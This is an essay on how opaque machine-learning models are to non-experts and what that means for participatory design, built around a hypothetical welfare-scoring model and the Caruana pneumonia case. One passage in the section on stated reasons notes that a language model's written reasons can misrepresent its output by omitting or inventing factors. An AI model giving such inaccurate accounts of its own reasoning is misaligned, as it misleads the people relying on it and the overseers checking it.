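# The opacity of machine learning to non-experts and what it means for participation in design

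## How a model is trained and what participatory design asks for

In machine learning, a computer works out the rule for a task from examples, instead of a programmer writing the rule. The result is a model, a mathematical function that turns inputs into an output such as a score, a label or a text. Banks, hospitals and welfare offices use models in decisions about people. Most of those people cannot find out how a model arrived at its output, or could not understand the explanation if they got one. Researchers call this opacity. It depends on the person as well as the system, so a model can be opaque to an applicant and much less opaque to the engineer who built it.

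Participatory design is a tradition, about half a century old, in which the people affected by a technology share in the decisions that shape it. It developed around computer systems whose rules programmers had written by hand. Machine learning raises the awkward question of whether people can help design something they cannot read. Most of the people affected are non-experts, meaning only that they have no training in machine learning. A caseworker or a claimant may well know more about the benefit system than anyone on the engineering team. Both are stakeholders, the usual term for anyone who uses a system or is affected by it.

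### A model that scores benefit applications

Suppose a city receives more applications for income support than its caseworkers can examine closely, and wants a model to pick out the ones worth a second look. This example is hypothetical, but Amsterdam piloted a very similar system called Smart Check. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes how that system used municipal records (addresses, family composition, income, assets, earlier claims) to give each application a risk score. The Dutch government's public register of algorithms lists 15 data points for the system and notes that an employee checked the flagged applications.

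The invented city's team starts by choosing features, the measured properties of a case that the model takes as input. It chooses three: how many times the applicant has moved house in the past two years, how many required documents are missing, and the gap, in hundreds of euros, between the applicant's stated monthly income and the income in the tax records. Anything the team leaves out, such as a long illness, cannot affect the score.

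Next it takes 10,000 closed applications and labels each with a 1 if a caseworker's investigation found that the applicant had claimed too much, or a 0 if it did not. It sets 2,000 of these aside and keeps the other 8,000 as the training set, the examples from which the computer will learn. The same method works for very different tasks. *Excavating AI* explains that to get a model that tells apples from oranges, a developer collects and labels thousands of pictures of each.

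The team must also choose an objective, the quantity that training minimizes or maximizes. A common choice is to give each case a penalty equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label, and to minimize the average penalty over all 8,000 cases. If an application is labelled 1, the penalty is about 0.1 when the model scores it at 0.9 and about 2.3 when the model scores it at 0.1. Scoring an honest family at 0.9 adds the same penalty as scoring an overpaid claim at 0.1, whatever hardship each error causes, unless the team weights the two errors differently.

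The computer starts learning only at this stage. In one of the simplest workable forms, the model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and converts the sum z into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The three weights and the constant are its parameters, the numbers inside a model that are set during training and determine what it computes. All four start at zero, so every application initially scores 0.5.

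The model next receives a past application with two house moves, one missing document, an income gap of 200 euros and the label 1. Its score of 0.5 is too low by 0.5. Training changes each weight by this error multiplied by the feature's value and a small step size, here 0.1. It treats the constant as the weight of a feature whose value is always 1. The weights for moves and for the income gap therefore rise by 0.10, the weight for missing documents and the constant rise by 0.05, and the same application now scores 0.62. An application with the label 0 shifts the weights and the constant in the opposite direction. After many passes through the training set, the constant might settle at −3.0 and the weights at 0.6 for each move, 0.8 for each missing document and 0.3 for each hundred euros of income gap.

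A new applicant has the same two moves, one missing document and 200-euro gap. The sum is −3.0 + 1.2 + 0.8 + 0.6 = −0.4, which gives a score of 0.40. The city sends an application to review if its score is above a threshold. This application would be reviewed with a threshold of 0.35 but not with one of 0.5.

The team evaluates the model on the 2,000 cases it held back, because good results on cases that shaped the parameters would prove little. Suppose 200 of the held-back cases are labelled 1. With the threshold at 0.35, the model flags 300 applications, 120 of them correctly, so 180 people would face a needless review and 80 overpaid claims would go through. With the threshold at 0.5, it flags 140 applications, 80 of them correctly, so there would be 60 needless reviews and 120 missed overpaid claims. Calculation can't settle which threshold is better, because that depends on what a needless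 review does to a household that is short of money and on who gets to judge that.

The team's formalism is the mathematical form in which it has written the model, the objective and the evaluation. An official might instead have written a rule that sends an application to review if a required document is missing and the income gap is 200 euros or more. An applicant who asks why can see the rule that decided the case. They can answer that the document was in the file, or that the rule is unfair, and the council can strike it out.

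The trained model has no such line. In this toy version, an engineer can still work out that the missing document changed the result, since the score would otherwise have been 0.23. But nobody chose the 0.8. Training produced it from 8,000 old case files and a formula for penalties. A realistic model may have hundreds of features that act in combination, or may be a neural network, a large web of simple calculations with anything from thousands to many billions of parameters. Even the engineer's simple calculation is then hard to reproduce. Blackwell, a computer scientist at Cambridge, says more generally that statistical models of the world determine how machine-learning systems behave, a role that explicit symbolic descriptions used to play. Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Participatory AI* that this indirectness makes it hard for non-experts to understand, predict or contest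 the output.

### What the trade unions started

In 1970 the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union decided to do its own research on the computer systems that employers were bringing into factories. Kuhn and Winograd, in *Participatory Design*, trace the field to this work and to Kristen Nygaard, a computer scientist who had co-developed the programming language SIMULA and now worked with the union's members. The project began conventionally, with researchers investigating and local unions serving as reference groups. Ehn, a researcher in two of the later projects, writes in *Scandinavian Design* that this failed because union members could not apply the findings to their daily work. The two sides then swapped roles. Local unions at four workplaces chose the problems, and their members met for two or three hours at least twice a week, with the researchers assisting them.

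The best-known result was a series of "data agreements" with employers. A national agreement followed in April 1975, obliging management to inform shop stewards about planned systems before its decisions took effect, "in a language that can be understood by nonspecialists", and to open all documentation about software and hardware to the employees' representatives. This was a fairly strict rule against opacity. It would help an applicant in the invented city less, because even if the council published all its code and all four parameters in plain language, the reason for the 0.8 would still be in the case files.

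Sweden's DEMOS project (1975–1979) and Denmark's DUE (1977–1980) carried the approach further. In one DEMOS case, at a locomotive repair shop in Örebro, the state railway wanted a planning system that would break repair jobs into tiny timed steps, such as fetching two tools, going to the carriage, crawling into position and removing the cotter pin. Management put at least one union representative on each project group. Ehn reports that the union's chance of influencing the design through these groups was almost illusory, because how the shop would plan its work in future was never on the agenda. The union set up its own investigation with 14 participants and help from the researchers, demanded a halt until there was an agreement, and got management to accept its position. Repair workers then drew up an alternative in which work teams planned their own jobs. In Örebro, technical ignorance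 seems to have been a smaller obstacle than management's control over what the groups could discuss.

UTOPIA (1981–1984), a project with the Nordic Graphic Workers' Union, moved from bargaining over technology to designing it. Researchers and newspaper workers set out to specify a computer system for page make-up. The designers first tried to communicate through diagrams of data and information flows, but ran into severe difficulties because, as Bjerknes and Bratteteig explain in *User Participation and Democracy* (1995), such descriptions were too abstract. Communication improved once the team built mock-ups, with paper boxes for the mouse and the laser printer and large drawings for the screen. The workers could lay out pages on these drawings and show what they needed. Formal descriptions were therefore an obstacle to participation in design long before models were trained on workers'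 files.

Ehn calls what happened around those boxes mutual learning. The graphic workers learned what computers could and could not do, and the designers learned the craft of page make-up. *Participation, the camel and the elephant of design* (Greenbaum and Loi, 2012) lists mutual learning among the tradition's guiding principles, along with equalising power relations and democratic practices. Bjerknes and Bratteteig give three usual reasons for involving users. The first is that it improves the knowledge that goes into a system, the second is that it gives people realistic expectations and lowers their resistance to change, and the third is that people have a right to take part in decisions likely to affect their work. The first two would appeal to any sensible manager, but the third is political and makes participatory design more than a method for getting better software. Bjerknes and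 Bratteteig also distinguish participation, meaning involvement in the work of development, from influence, meaning power over design decisions. The representatives in Örebro's project groups participated but had hardly any influence.

Part of the claim became law in Norway and Sweden. Norway's Work Environment Act of 1977 provided for employees to participate in designing the systems used to plan and perform work. Teaching material from the University of Oslo (2022) traces the present Act's section on participation to Nygaard's work with the unions. Sweden's Joint Regulation Act, also of 1977, required employers to negotiate before making major changes in production, but let them decide if the talks failed.

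Participatory design also has a mixed record in practice. The vendor of the UTOPIA system ran short of capital and never finished a commercial product. Bjerknes and Bratteteig also fault the project for serving one skilled trade at the expense of other workers, including the women who typed up journalists' copy. Philip Kraft and Jørgen Bansler claimed in 1992 that the Scandinavian research had had little or no effect on society. The gap between participation and influence persisted after the trade-union projects. In *Participatory AI Justice in HCI*, a review of human-computer interaction research, Lupetti, Zaga and Cila (2026) report that stakeholders in AI projects mostly give input on separate details of implementation and seldom make the key design decisions. In the invented city, that would mean holding a workshop on the wording of the review letter after the council had already bought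 the model.

### Three challenges from machine learning

Tone Bratteteig, co-author of that 1995 assessment, returned to the subject with Guri Verne once machine learning had spread. In *Does AI make PD obsolete?* (2018), they asked which design decisions users can take part in when the technology includes AI ("PD" stands for participatory design). *Towards a New Participatory Approach for Designing Artificial Intelligence and Data-Driven Technologies* (2021) is the fullest reply. In it, Hossain and Ahmed, of the University of Toronto, identify three challenges that the earlier paper raises and answer each.

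The first concerns the designers. According to Hossain and Ahmed, designers cannot foresee the effects of what they design, because those effects lie deep in the statistical machinery and the training data, and they can hardly explain to others what they don't understand themselves. The benefit model shows how this could happen. A weight of 0.6 for each house move looks harmless, but it could send people to review who move often because they are fleeing a violent partner, even though no one on the team decided to do that. Mutual learning suffers because the designers have less to teach.

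Hossain and Ahmed object that Bratteteig and Verne define machine learning as training neural networks, which is only one part of it. They define it more broadly, as building a mathematical model from sample data so that it can make predictions or decisions without being explicitly programmed for the task. They argue that some models that fit this definition are easy to explain, such as the nearest-neighbour method, which labels a new case according to the labels of the most similar past cases. How readable such a model is remains open to dispute. Hossain and Ahmed concede that the first challenge holds for neural networks and for support vector machines, which draw a boundary between two classes in a transformed space that bears no simple relation to the original features.

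They are right about the definition, but explaining one decision by pointing to similar past cases is different from foreseeing what a model will do to everyone who applies. Those effects depend on the training set as heavily with a nearest-neighbour model as with any other. The exception also applies to fewer systems than it once did. Elmqvist and colleagues observe that developers now rarely build AI systems from scratch and typically adapt them from foundation models, which are very large general-purpose models. These are neural networks, and Hossain and Ahmed grant the point for neural networks.

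Explaining a model to participants takes time, even when an explanation is available. *Designing AI for Online-to-Offline Safety Risks with Young Women* (2022) reports on a participatory project about services that introduce people online who may later meet in person. Most participants had little or no familiarity with AI, so the researchers began with slide presentations and interactive exercises. These took time that participants needed for their own designs, and the examples of AI in them risked steering participants' ideas. The first study ran for four sessions without reaching model building, which took a separate study with mostly new participants. This is only one project, but it suggests that the first challenge has a practical side, which a more readable type of model would ease but not remove.

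The second challenge is that participants cannot judge a design idea within the span of a project, because its results show only over a longer period. A UTOPIA typesetter could lay out a page on a cardboard mock-up and know by the afternoon whether the arrangement worked. A cardboard mock-up of the benefit model would show what the caseworker's screen looks like, but not which families would appear on it. Bratteteig and Verne conclude that evaluation loses its meaning as a way to tell whether a design decision was right. They propose that participants instead discuss possible futures and look for designs that avoid the unwanted ones.

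Amsterdam's experience supports them up to a point. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's 'Responsible' Algorithm* (2025) reports that tests of Smart Check revealed biased results and that the city revised the model. Some biases remained in the live pilot, including one against women, and the city scrapped the system. Testing before launch had missed problems that appeared in use. Evaluation was still largely meaningful, since the tests caught some bias and the pilot led the city to stop, but it took longer than a series of workshops.

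Hossain and Ahmed agree about discussing futures, and they propose "agile participatory design" to address the problem of time. It divides an AI project into four phases: defining objectives, collecting data, developing the model and applying it. Users and stakeholders would take part in several phases, alongside partners such as ethicists, social workers and public-interest lawyers. Trusted activists would represent marginalised people who cannot attend. Alliances between these participants and management would then maintain the agreed vision after the project ends and help resist harmful changes. This would keep people in contact with a system long enough to see what it does, which is valuable, but it would not show them the effects any sooner. Just before the last phase, only the allied managers may approve the model for deployment, so management keeps the final decision, much as it did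 under Sweden's Act of 1977. Hossain and Ahmed said that their proposal still needed testing.

The third challenge arises when a system keeps learning after launch, because using it also trains it. Suppose the invented city adds its caseworkers' decisions to the training set every month. A caseworker who hurriedly approves flagged applications on a busy day would unintentionally train the model to treat similar applications as fine. Bratteteig and Verne worry that users will have to stay so conscious of the technology, for fear of teaching it the wrong thing, that it becomes less useful to them. In the trade-union projects, design ended and people got on with their work, but everyone who uses a system that keeps learning continues to design it, perhaps without knowing it.

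Hossain and Ahmed reply that such systems already have limited value for marginalised people, whose data and voices developers generally leave out, whether or not using a system also trains it. Involving them in the design process would help to make the data sets more diverse and to enforce fairness in the model. That demand is reasonable, but it addresses a different problem, since even a training set that was perfectly representative on the first day would do nothing about the busy Friday.

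In the abstract of their 2018 paper, Bratteteig and Verne conclude that AI challenges the participatory design tradition, that classic methods can be useful for parts of the design process, and that the new difficulties all stem from the way AI technologies change unpredictably over time. This last claim looks too broad, because if the city trains its model once and then leaves the parameters alone, the model does not change, and the first two challenges remain. Hossain and Ahmed also take the paper to argue that AI makes participatory design obsolete, which conflicts with the abstract. They themselves mention the paper's suggestion that designers use more elaborate design fiction, or scenarios that people can play out, which would be odd advice if Bratteteig and Verne thought participation was finished.

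Other readers have taken the paper more mildly. *Codesigning with AI in sight* (2022) cites it as an inspiring discussion of when and how participation can contribute to the design of AI. Bondre, writing for an institute for AI ethics at the Technical University of Munich, independently reaches a similar view, arguing that AI amplifies design problems that mostly existed before and that existing methods may work if designers adapt them. The paper's two authors also continued with the subject. The programme in Østfold University College's *Workshop papers* lists Bratteteig as an organiser of a 2024 workshop on participatory design and AI, and includes a contribution by Verne titled *Two challenges to consider when designing with AI*.

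## What makes a model opaque, and to whom

An applicant in the invented city might be unable to find out why the council is reviewing their claim. The council may keep its rule secret, or it may publish a formula that the applicant cannot read, or one with so many parts that the council's own engineers cannot follow it. Researchers call all of these situations opacity, but publishing the formula would fix only the first.

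### A relation between a system and a person

Discussions of opacity usually start from a definition that Humphreys (2008) proposed for computer simulations in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know all of its epistemically relevant elements at that time ("epistemic" means having to do with knowledge). What counts as relevant varies; for example, one mathematician may need to see a step of a proof that another considers too trivial to write down.

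Humphreys also defines a stronger version, essential opacity. A process is essentially opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know all the relevant elements of the process. He argues that most processes in computational science are essentially opaque to humans because the calculations are too fast and complex for any person or group to reproduce or understand in practice. Unlike ordinary opacity, which can end when somebody opens a file, essential opacity lasts as long as the process and the limits of human minds stay the same. Humphreys accepts that mathematicians might one day replace some of these computations with exact solutions, which would remove the opacity.

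According to Facchini and Termine, most researchers in explainable AI, the field that tries to make AI systems easier for people to understand, implicitly treat opacity as a property of the system itself, regardless of who is trying to understand it. On that view, opacity results from the system's complexity and its "sub-symbolic" nature, meaning that it computes with numbers that don't individually stand for anything recognisable. This view causes few problems for a neural network with a billion parameters, which is opaque to practically everyone. It is inadequate for the city's four-parameter model, which an engineer can understand at a glance but many applicants cannot understand at all.

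Humphreys's definition is better here, but it covers only knowledge. An applicant could memorise the benefit formula, and so know every element of it, yet be unable to tell whether one more missing document would send the claim to review. The definition also counts a system as opaque to anyone who doesn't know every relevant element, which is more than most people need to know. For questions about participation, a more useful definition is that a system is opaque to a person who cannot know or grasp what matters about how it reaches its outputs. Under this definition, the system is not opaque to an official who has the formula but hasn't looked at it.

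Whether an explanation of a model is adequate depends on what the person needs it for. Sullivan (2022), in *How Values Shape the Machine Learning Opacity Problem*, compares two secret machine-learning models that both use a person's zip code. One is COMPAS, which American courts have used to estimate whether a prisoner will reoffend. The other is imaginary and helps doctors choose patients for medical trials. A patient could reasonably be satisfied to hear that people in their area have a higher risk of a certain cancer, since medical decisions often rest on aggregate patterns. A prisoner who loses parole because of their neighbourhood's crime rate would object that the judge should consider what this particular prisoner would do. The same short explanation is therefore enough for the patient but not for the prisoner, even though the two models may be equally hard to inspect.

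### Burrell's three forms

Jenna Burrell's *How the machine 'thinks'* (2016) divides opacity into three forms. Later classifications often start from this division, including those in *Four Facets of AI Transparency* (Larsson et al., 2022) and *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018).

One form of opacity is deliberate secrecy, which protects a company or public body and may also deceive people. Selbst and Barocas add that people may not know that a scoring system exists, or may know about it but not how it works. An organisation can have understandable motives for secrecy, such as protecting a trade secret or stopping people from manipulating their data to get a better score. As Selbst and Barocas point out, none of this is unique to machine learning. To remedy it, a law or a court can order disclosure, much as the Norwegian agreement of 1975 obliged employers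 to open their system documentation to the unions.

Burrell's next form of opacity is technical illiteracy. Reading and writing code is a specialist skill, so published code may be useless to the person it affects. Lo (2022), in *The paradoxical transparency of opaque machine learning*, suggests teaching children to program, but that would take too long to help someone whose claim is under review this month. It would be quicker to have an adviser read the code for the applicant, or to require the council to explain its rules in ordinary language.

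The last form is a mismatch between how a machine-learning model works and how people reason. Training adjusts many numbers together to reduce a penalty, whether or not they correspond to ideas a person would use. Burrell illustrates this with a neural network that recognises handwritten digits. Such a network takes in the brightness of every pixel, passes weighted sums of those values to a layer of intermediate calculations called nodes, and combines the nodes' results into a score for each digit.

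A person explaining why a figure is a 7 would mention the bar across the top and the slanting stroke. Lo discusses this example and says that in a network of only a hundred nodes, a data scientist can inspect the weights and make, at best, an educated guess that certain nodes respond to a straight line or a slant. Even that network would be large by human standards, with 41,110 parameters if it took images of 20 by 20 pixels and had a single layer of 100 nodes between the pixels and the ten digit scores.

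Burrell's other example is a spam filter. A simple filter gives every word in its vocabulary a weight, adds up the weights of the words in an email, and rejects the email if the total is over a threshold. Suppose a stranger writes to ask for help moving a dead general's fortune out of the country. A human reader recognises the swindle from the story. The filter uses only the words, and it might reject the email because "our", "visit" and "please" take the total over the threshold. Anyone can check the addition, but the recipient would give a different reason for deleting the email.

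Neither disclosure nor education removes this mismatch. A developer can choose a model simple enough for people to follow, though Lo warns that this would give up much of what makes machine learning powerful. Another option is to judge the model by testing its outputs. Walmsley (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Value of Transparency*, proposes contestability for systems whose inner workings no one can understand, so that people can at least challenge a result. An institution can also refuse to let a machine make decisions that nobody can explain.

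One system can be opaque in several ways. Sullivan describes COMPAS as opaque both because its developer will not disclose the algorithm and because the algorithm uses machine learning. Even if a court ordered the developer to disclose it, the judge and the prisoner might still be unable to follow the model. Lo notes that institutions can benefit from confusing these kinds of opacity, for instance by concealing a deception and blaming the opacity of computers.

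### Rules too complex to follow and rules that make no sense

Selbst and Barocas distinguish two difficulties within the mismatch between models and human reasoning. A model is inscrutable if its rules are so complex, numerous and interdependent that people cannot follow them. It is nonintuitive if people can follow the rules but cannot sensibly explain why the relationships in them hold.

To understand a model, they argue, a person must at least be able to simulate it mentally, working out what output a given input would produce. They list four mathematical properties that affect how hard this is: linearity, monotonicity, continuity and dimensionality. The city's model does fairly well on them. Its weighted sum is linear, since each missing document adds 0.8 regardless of the rest of the application. The score is monotonic, because more house moves always raise it. It is also continuous,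 so a slightly larger income gap raises it slightly, although the threshold then creates a jump between no letter and a letter.

Dimensionality is the number of variables. People can picture three at most, and three features plus a score already make four. The city's model is still manageable because each feature affects the score separately. A model with 20 yes-or-no features whose effects depended on one another would have 1,048,576 possible combinations to keep track of.

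A rule can be very short and easy to read but still nonintuitive. Selbst and Barocas quote the legal scholar Paul Ohm, who imagines marketers choosing which style of shoe to advertise to us based on the fruit we most often eat for breakfast. No one can say why that rule would work. Selbst and Barocas avoid the word "counterintuitive" because it suggests that a rule contradicts our expectations, whereas in these cases we have no intuition about what to expect. They do not think that requiring rules to rely on causal relationships would solve the problem, because the causes of human behaviour can be just as strange as the correlations.

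A model can leave out the reason for a pattern it has learned, and sometimes that reason is the most important fact about the model. Sullivan recounts an attempt to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could concentrate on them and let others recover at home. The most accurate model was a neural network that nobody could read. A more readable, rule-based model that learned from the same data rated patients with asthma as having a very low risk of death, because hospitals put such patients straight into intensive care, which kept them alive. The researchers inferred that the neural network had probably learned something similar, and they did not use it.

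The asthma rule was easy to understand, but anyone who acted on it would have sent home some of the patients who most needed treatment. Someone who knew how the hospital worked could have explained the rule without knowing anything about machine learning. Selbst and Barocas therefore prescribe a sensible description of the rules when a model is inscrutable, and an account of why the rules are what they are when it is nonintuitive. They would look for that account in records of how the developers built the model, including the options they considered and rejected. The description has to come first, because nobody can judge whether a rule makes sense before knowing what it is.

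### How the parameters got there and what they captured

Philosophers of science have also asked what even experts fail to understand about a neural network. A network is inference-opaque if experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, a given input leads to a given output. It is training-opaque if they cannot say how its parameters came from the training data.

A model can have one of these problems without the other. A spam filter might store, for each of a million words and phrases, the share of past messages containing it that were spam. Nobody could hold in mind how the filter weighed a long email, but anyone with the old messages could check a single number by counting. The city's model is closer to the reverse. An engineer can follow every score, but the 0.8 came from many thousands of small corrections, each of which depended on the weights left by the earlier ones. Large neural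 networks have both problems.

*The Opacity of Descent*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that training is the hardest part of machine learning to understand. Researchers can explain to one another the ideas behind a network's structure and objective, but they cannot foresee what kind of solution training will find, and they learn only afterwards which features the network relies on. If that is right, an engineer at a design workshop could honestly explain every choice the team had made and still be unable to tell the participants what the model would do with their files.

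Another pair of terms is how-opacity and what-opacity. How-opacity concerns how training changes a model in response to data, so it is close to training-opacity. What-opacity concerns what the model has learned, that is, the patterns in the data that its predictions depend on. It is related to inference-opacity, but is more about the data and the world behind them than about how one input leads to one output. For example, the developers of the pneumonia network could have known every step of its training without knowing that it had connected asthma with survival. Knowing about that connection would have been much more useful to hospital staff than knowing the training steps.

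### Three cases

Suppose the council goes back to the official's written rule about a missing document and an income gap of 200 euros or more, and keeps it confidential. The rule is then opaque to applicants only because it is secret, and it isn't opaque to the officials who apply it. It isn't essentially opaque in Humphreys's sense, because applicants could understand it as soon as they saw it. A welfare adviser who had seen enough review letters might even work it out without being shown it. The council may be right to object that dishonest applicants would keep their misstatements to 190 euros if it published the rule, but Selbst and Barocas observe that people will try to manipulate any fixed procedure, whether or not it involves an algorithm.

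Suppose a company publishes every parameter of a language model as large as OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 175 billion according to Lo. Reading them at one per second would take about 5,500 years, and someone who finished would learn very little, because what each number contributes depends on so many of the others. This mismatch with human reasoning affects everyone, including the company's engineers. A user who cannot read code also faces technical illiteracy, and a programming course would still leave that user with the same mismatch the engineers face. If the company withholds the training set, all outsiders also face secrecy, however expert they are. The user then faces all three of Burrell's forms of opacity, an independent researcher faces two, and the engineers face one.

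Finally, the council publishes its four-parameter formula, and an applicant who doesn't read algebra looks it up. The obstacle here is technical illiteracy, if the term covers mathematical notation as well as code, and the engineer doesn't face it. Teaching the applicant algebra would help, but rewriting the formula as points would be easier. Applicants would get 6 points for each house move, 8 for each missing document and 3 for each hundred euros of income gap, and anyone with 24 or more would be reviewed. If the city records the gap in whole hundreds, this gives the same decisions as the formula with a threshold of 0.35. The applicant with two moves, one missing document and a gap of 200 euros has 26 points, and handing in the document would bring that down to 18.

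The points system removes the opacity of the notation without changing the model. The applicant may then ask why moving house should count 6 points against them, and the engineer can only say that the figure was derived from 8,000 old files. So a person can do the sum, and know how to avoid a review, but still find the rule nonintuitive. This much understanding may be enough for someone who wants to get through the process, but it is less satisfactory for someone the council has asked to help decide whether the rule is fair.

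### What the experts cannot read either

Lo argues that machine learning in one respect narrows the gap between the people who build systems and everyone else, because the builders cannot interpret the trained parameters either. The usual worry is that machine learning widens this gap.

Ordinary software is hardly transparent either. In 1967 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky wrote that a programmer begins to lose track of a program's internal details after repeated changes. Even so, people write software in statements that others can understand, and the programmers generally have a good grasp of the logic behind its behavior. Outsiders have to reconstruct that logic from a huge body of code. Publishing the code doesn't guarantee that anyone will read it. Lo cites a finding that security flaws already present in the earliest version examined of OpenBSD, an open-source operating system, had a median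 lifetime of at least 2.6 years.

Machine learning moves most of the complexity from the code into the parameters. The remaining code is comparatively short because developers can take most training methods ready-made from software libraries. Lo contends that if outsiders had equal access to the training process, insiders would have no distinct advantage in understanding the resulting model.

Even experts can misinterpret a single weight in a simple model, and Lo gives one reason why. Developers commonly use regularisation, which shrinks the parameters so that the model performs better on new cases. In a model that predicts the price of flats, location might have a larger weight than the number of rooms before regularisation and a smaller one afterwards. The weights still give some idea of what affects the prediction, but an expert who read them as measurements of the housing market could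 easily be wrong.

Lo concludes that regulators should worry less about making parameters readable and instead require independent audits of how companies train their models. A small audit team could examine the data, how the company cleaned them, the short training code and the model's predictions. Companies would also find it harder to refuse by citing trade secrecy, because the complexity no longer lies in the code or in patentable algorithms. Lo calls the result a paradoxical transparency, in which outsiders could inspect how a model was trained even though nobody can read the model itself.

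Lo acknowledges that the argument has a limit, since developers still know more than non-experts about how they collect the data, which model they choose, how they configure it and which features they specify. This remaining inequality is large, and in the invented city it includes the decisions to count house moves, leave out illness and use the 10,000 old applications. The engineers know about all of these choices, but the applicants know only what the council tells them.

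The equality that Lo describes also depends on the model being too complex for anyone to read. It doesn't exist with the four-parameter formula, which the engineer understands but many applicants don't. Lo thinks that readable models rarely reach industry. However, Selbst and Barocas note that in areas such as credit, where models help distribute important opportunities, specialists have usually crafted the features by hand, such as length of employment. An expert can at least reason about inputs like that. Insiders can also run even a very large model on thousands of altered cases and see what changes, which outsiders can do only if someone gives them access. If researchers learn to read large models, which Lo considered unlikely in 2022, experts will probably benefit first, and part of the old gap between them and non-experts will return.

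People outside the company don't gain a say just because its engineers don't understand the parameters either. Lo expects few private companies to admit auditors without incentives or regulation, and warns that if a system conceals biases, feedback channels can become a way to co-opt people who don't know about those biases. Suppose the city's investigators had always looked hardest at applicants from two districts, and only the engineers knew this. A tenants' representative on the design panel could approve the model in good faith, and the council could then tell both districts that their own representative had agreed to it.

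## What counts as the rationale of a model

A tenants' representative on the city's design panel might ask why the benefit model sends people who have moved house twice to review. An engineer could answer that the team included house moves because caseworkers had complained about out-of-date addresses, or that each move adds 0.6 to the sum. If the city had bought a language model to write a note beside each recommendation, the representative could read the note instead. All three explanations could pass for the model's rationale, but one can be sound while another is wrong.

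### Where each kind of reason can be found

The designers' reasons explain why the team chose the model's data, objective and threshold. They survive, if at all, in minutes, contracts, emails and the memories of the people involved. Most of the documents are in ordinary language, which a claimant could follow if the council released them. An old email might show that the team used house moves only because the column was already in the database, and that somebody made up the official reason later. Or the team may have sincerely but wrongly believed, for instance, that people who move often are careless with paperwork.

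The computation is what the model does with an input to get an output. The parameters and the code record it completely, though few people can read them, and nobody can when the model is large. Claims about the computation are the easiest to refute, because anyone who can run the model can change one input and see what happens. If an official insists that house moves hardly matter, the engineer can take the applicant with two moves, one missing document and a 200-euro gap, and rerun the model with one move instead of two. The score falls from 0.40 to 0.27, below the threshold of 0.35.

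A language model's stated reasons are the text it generates alongside its answer. They appear on the screen or in a log the developer keeps, and anyone who knows the language can read them. They give a false account of the output if they omit something that changed the answer or name a factor that made no difference. Detecting this usually takes an experiment on the model, because a closer reading of the text is unlikely to reveal it.

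### The asthma patients

The computation in the pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low-risk was readable, but the reason for using it was bad. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the original project of the mid-1990s and repeats it with a newer type of model. The data covered 14,199 pneumonia patients, about 11% of whom died, with 46 features for each. The new model gives every feature its own risk score, adds a few scores for pairs of features, and converts the total into a probability with the same formula as the city's model. A doctor can view each score as a graph, and the graph for asthma showed that having it lowered the predicted risk of death.

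That was a correct summary of the records. The mistake was that the project wanted to use it to decide who could safely stay out of hospital. Sullivan quotes an assumption the original researchers wrote down in 1997, that a patient with a very low probability of dying when treated in hospital would also have a very low probability of dying at home. This is a designers' reason in plain English, and a respiratory nurse might well have objected to it. Nobody could have refuted it from the parameters alone, because they held no information about how asthma patients fare without intensive care.

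The same computation can be reasonable for a different purpose. In the slides *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) calls the unrepaired model correct for actuarial use and good for health insurers, but says it needs repair before it is used to guide treatment. An insurer wants to predict what will happen to patients under the care they actually get, and the records contain outcomes under that care.

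Caruana and colleagues suggest deleting the asthma score or redrawing its graph so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Either repair is easy to carry out, but it is harder to decide how much asthma should raise the risk. The figure can't be estimated from the records because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and it would be unethical to withhold care from some of them to find out. Doctors would have to use their judgement to set it.

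Other graphs were also puzzling. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain appeared to lower the risk, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that those patients also got earlier or more aggressive care. The risk jumped at age 67, perhaps because of retirement, and again at 86, perhaps because practitioners treat the very old differently. The heart-rate graph looked odd because the records contained no rates between 40 and 120, apparently because someone had entered every normal rate as zero. In a model without such graphs, these patterns would probably have gone unnoticed.

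This also explains why the original team rejected its neural networks. The team knew several ways to correct the asthma error in a network, but it worried about errors it couldn't see. For example, a network might have rated pregnant women as low-risk because they, too, had received aggressive treatment. The team chose logistic regression, the type of model the invented city uses, which had learned the same wrong lesson about asthma but held it in a single weight that a person could change. This choice made predictions worse on one dataset, where the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.77. AUC, the usual measure, is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen patient who died above a randomly chosen survivor.

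Ratti and Graves (2022) argue that explaining design choices matters as much as explaining outputs. The pneumonia case supports them. An explanation of one patient's score could have read "low risk, partly because of asthma", which would have been accurate but dangerous. The hospital needed to examine the decision to treat deaths in hospital as a guide to who could go home. But the team had written that assumption down, and it was a readable model that showed where the assumption failed. Records of design choices would probably not have been enough without some view of the computation.

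### When equally accurate models disagree

A team could usually have built many other models that performed about as well as the one it chose, and these can disagree about a particular person. Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of the same crime. On the pneumonia data, five methods that Caruana and colleagues compared had AUCs between 0.843 and 0.858. These figures summarize performance across thousands of patients, so two methods could have nearly the same AUC but rank an individual patient quite differently.

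The city's points system gives 6 points for a house move, 8 for a missing document and 3 for each hundred euros of income gap, and an application is reviewed if it reaches 24. Suppose a colleague trains a second model on an earlier year's files, and its points are 2, 8 and 5 with the same cut-off. On the held-back cases, each model flags 300 applications and classifies 87% of all the cases correctly. If 220 applications are flagged by both, each model flags 80 that the other lets through, so whether 160 households are reviewed depends on which model the city happened to pick.

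| Applicant | Existing model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Two moves, one missing document, 200-euro gap | 26 points, review | 22 points, no review |
| No moves, one missing document, 400-euro gap | 20 points, no review | 28 points, review |

The city can truthfully tell the first applicant how the existing model reached 26 points, but not that the evidence required a review, because an equally accurate model would not have led to one. If the applicant asks why the city uses the model that counts moves so heavily, the city can't answer that it is more accurate. It has to give the designers' reason for choosing that model or admit that it has none.

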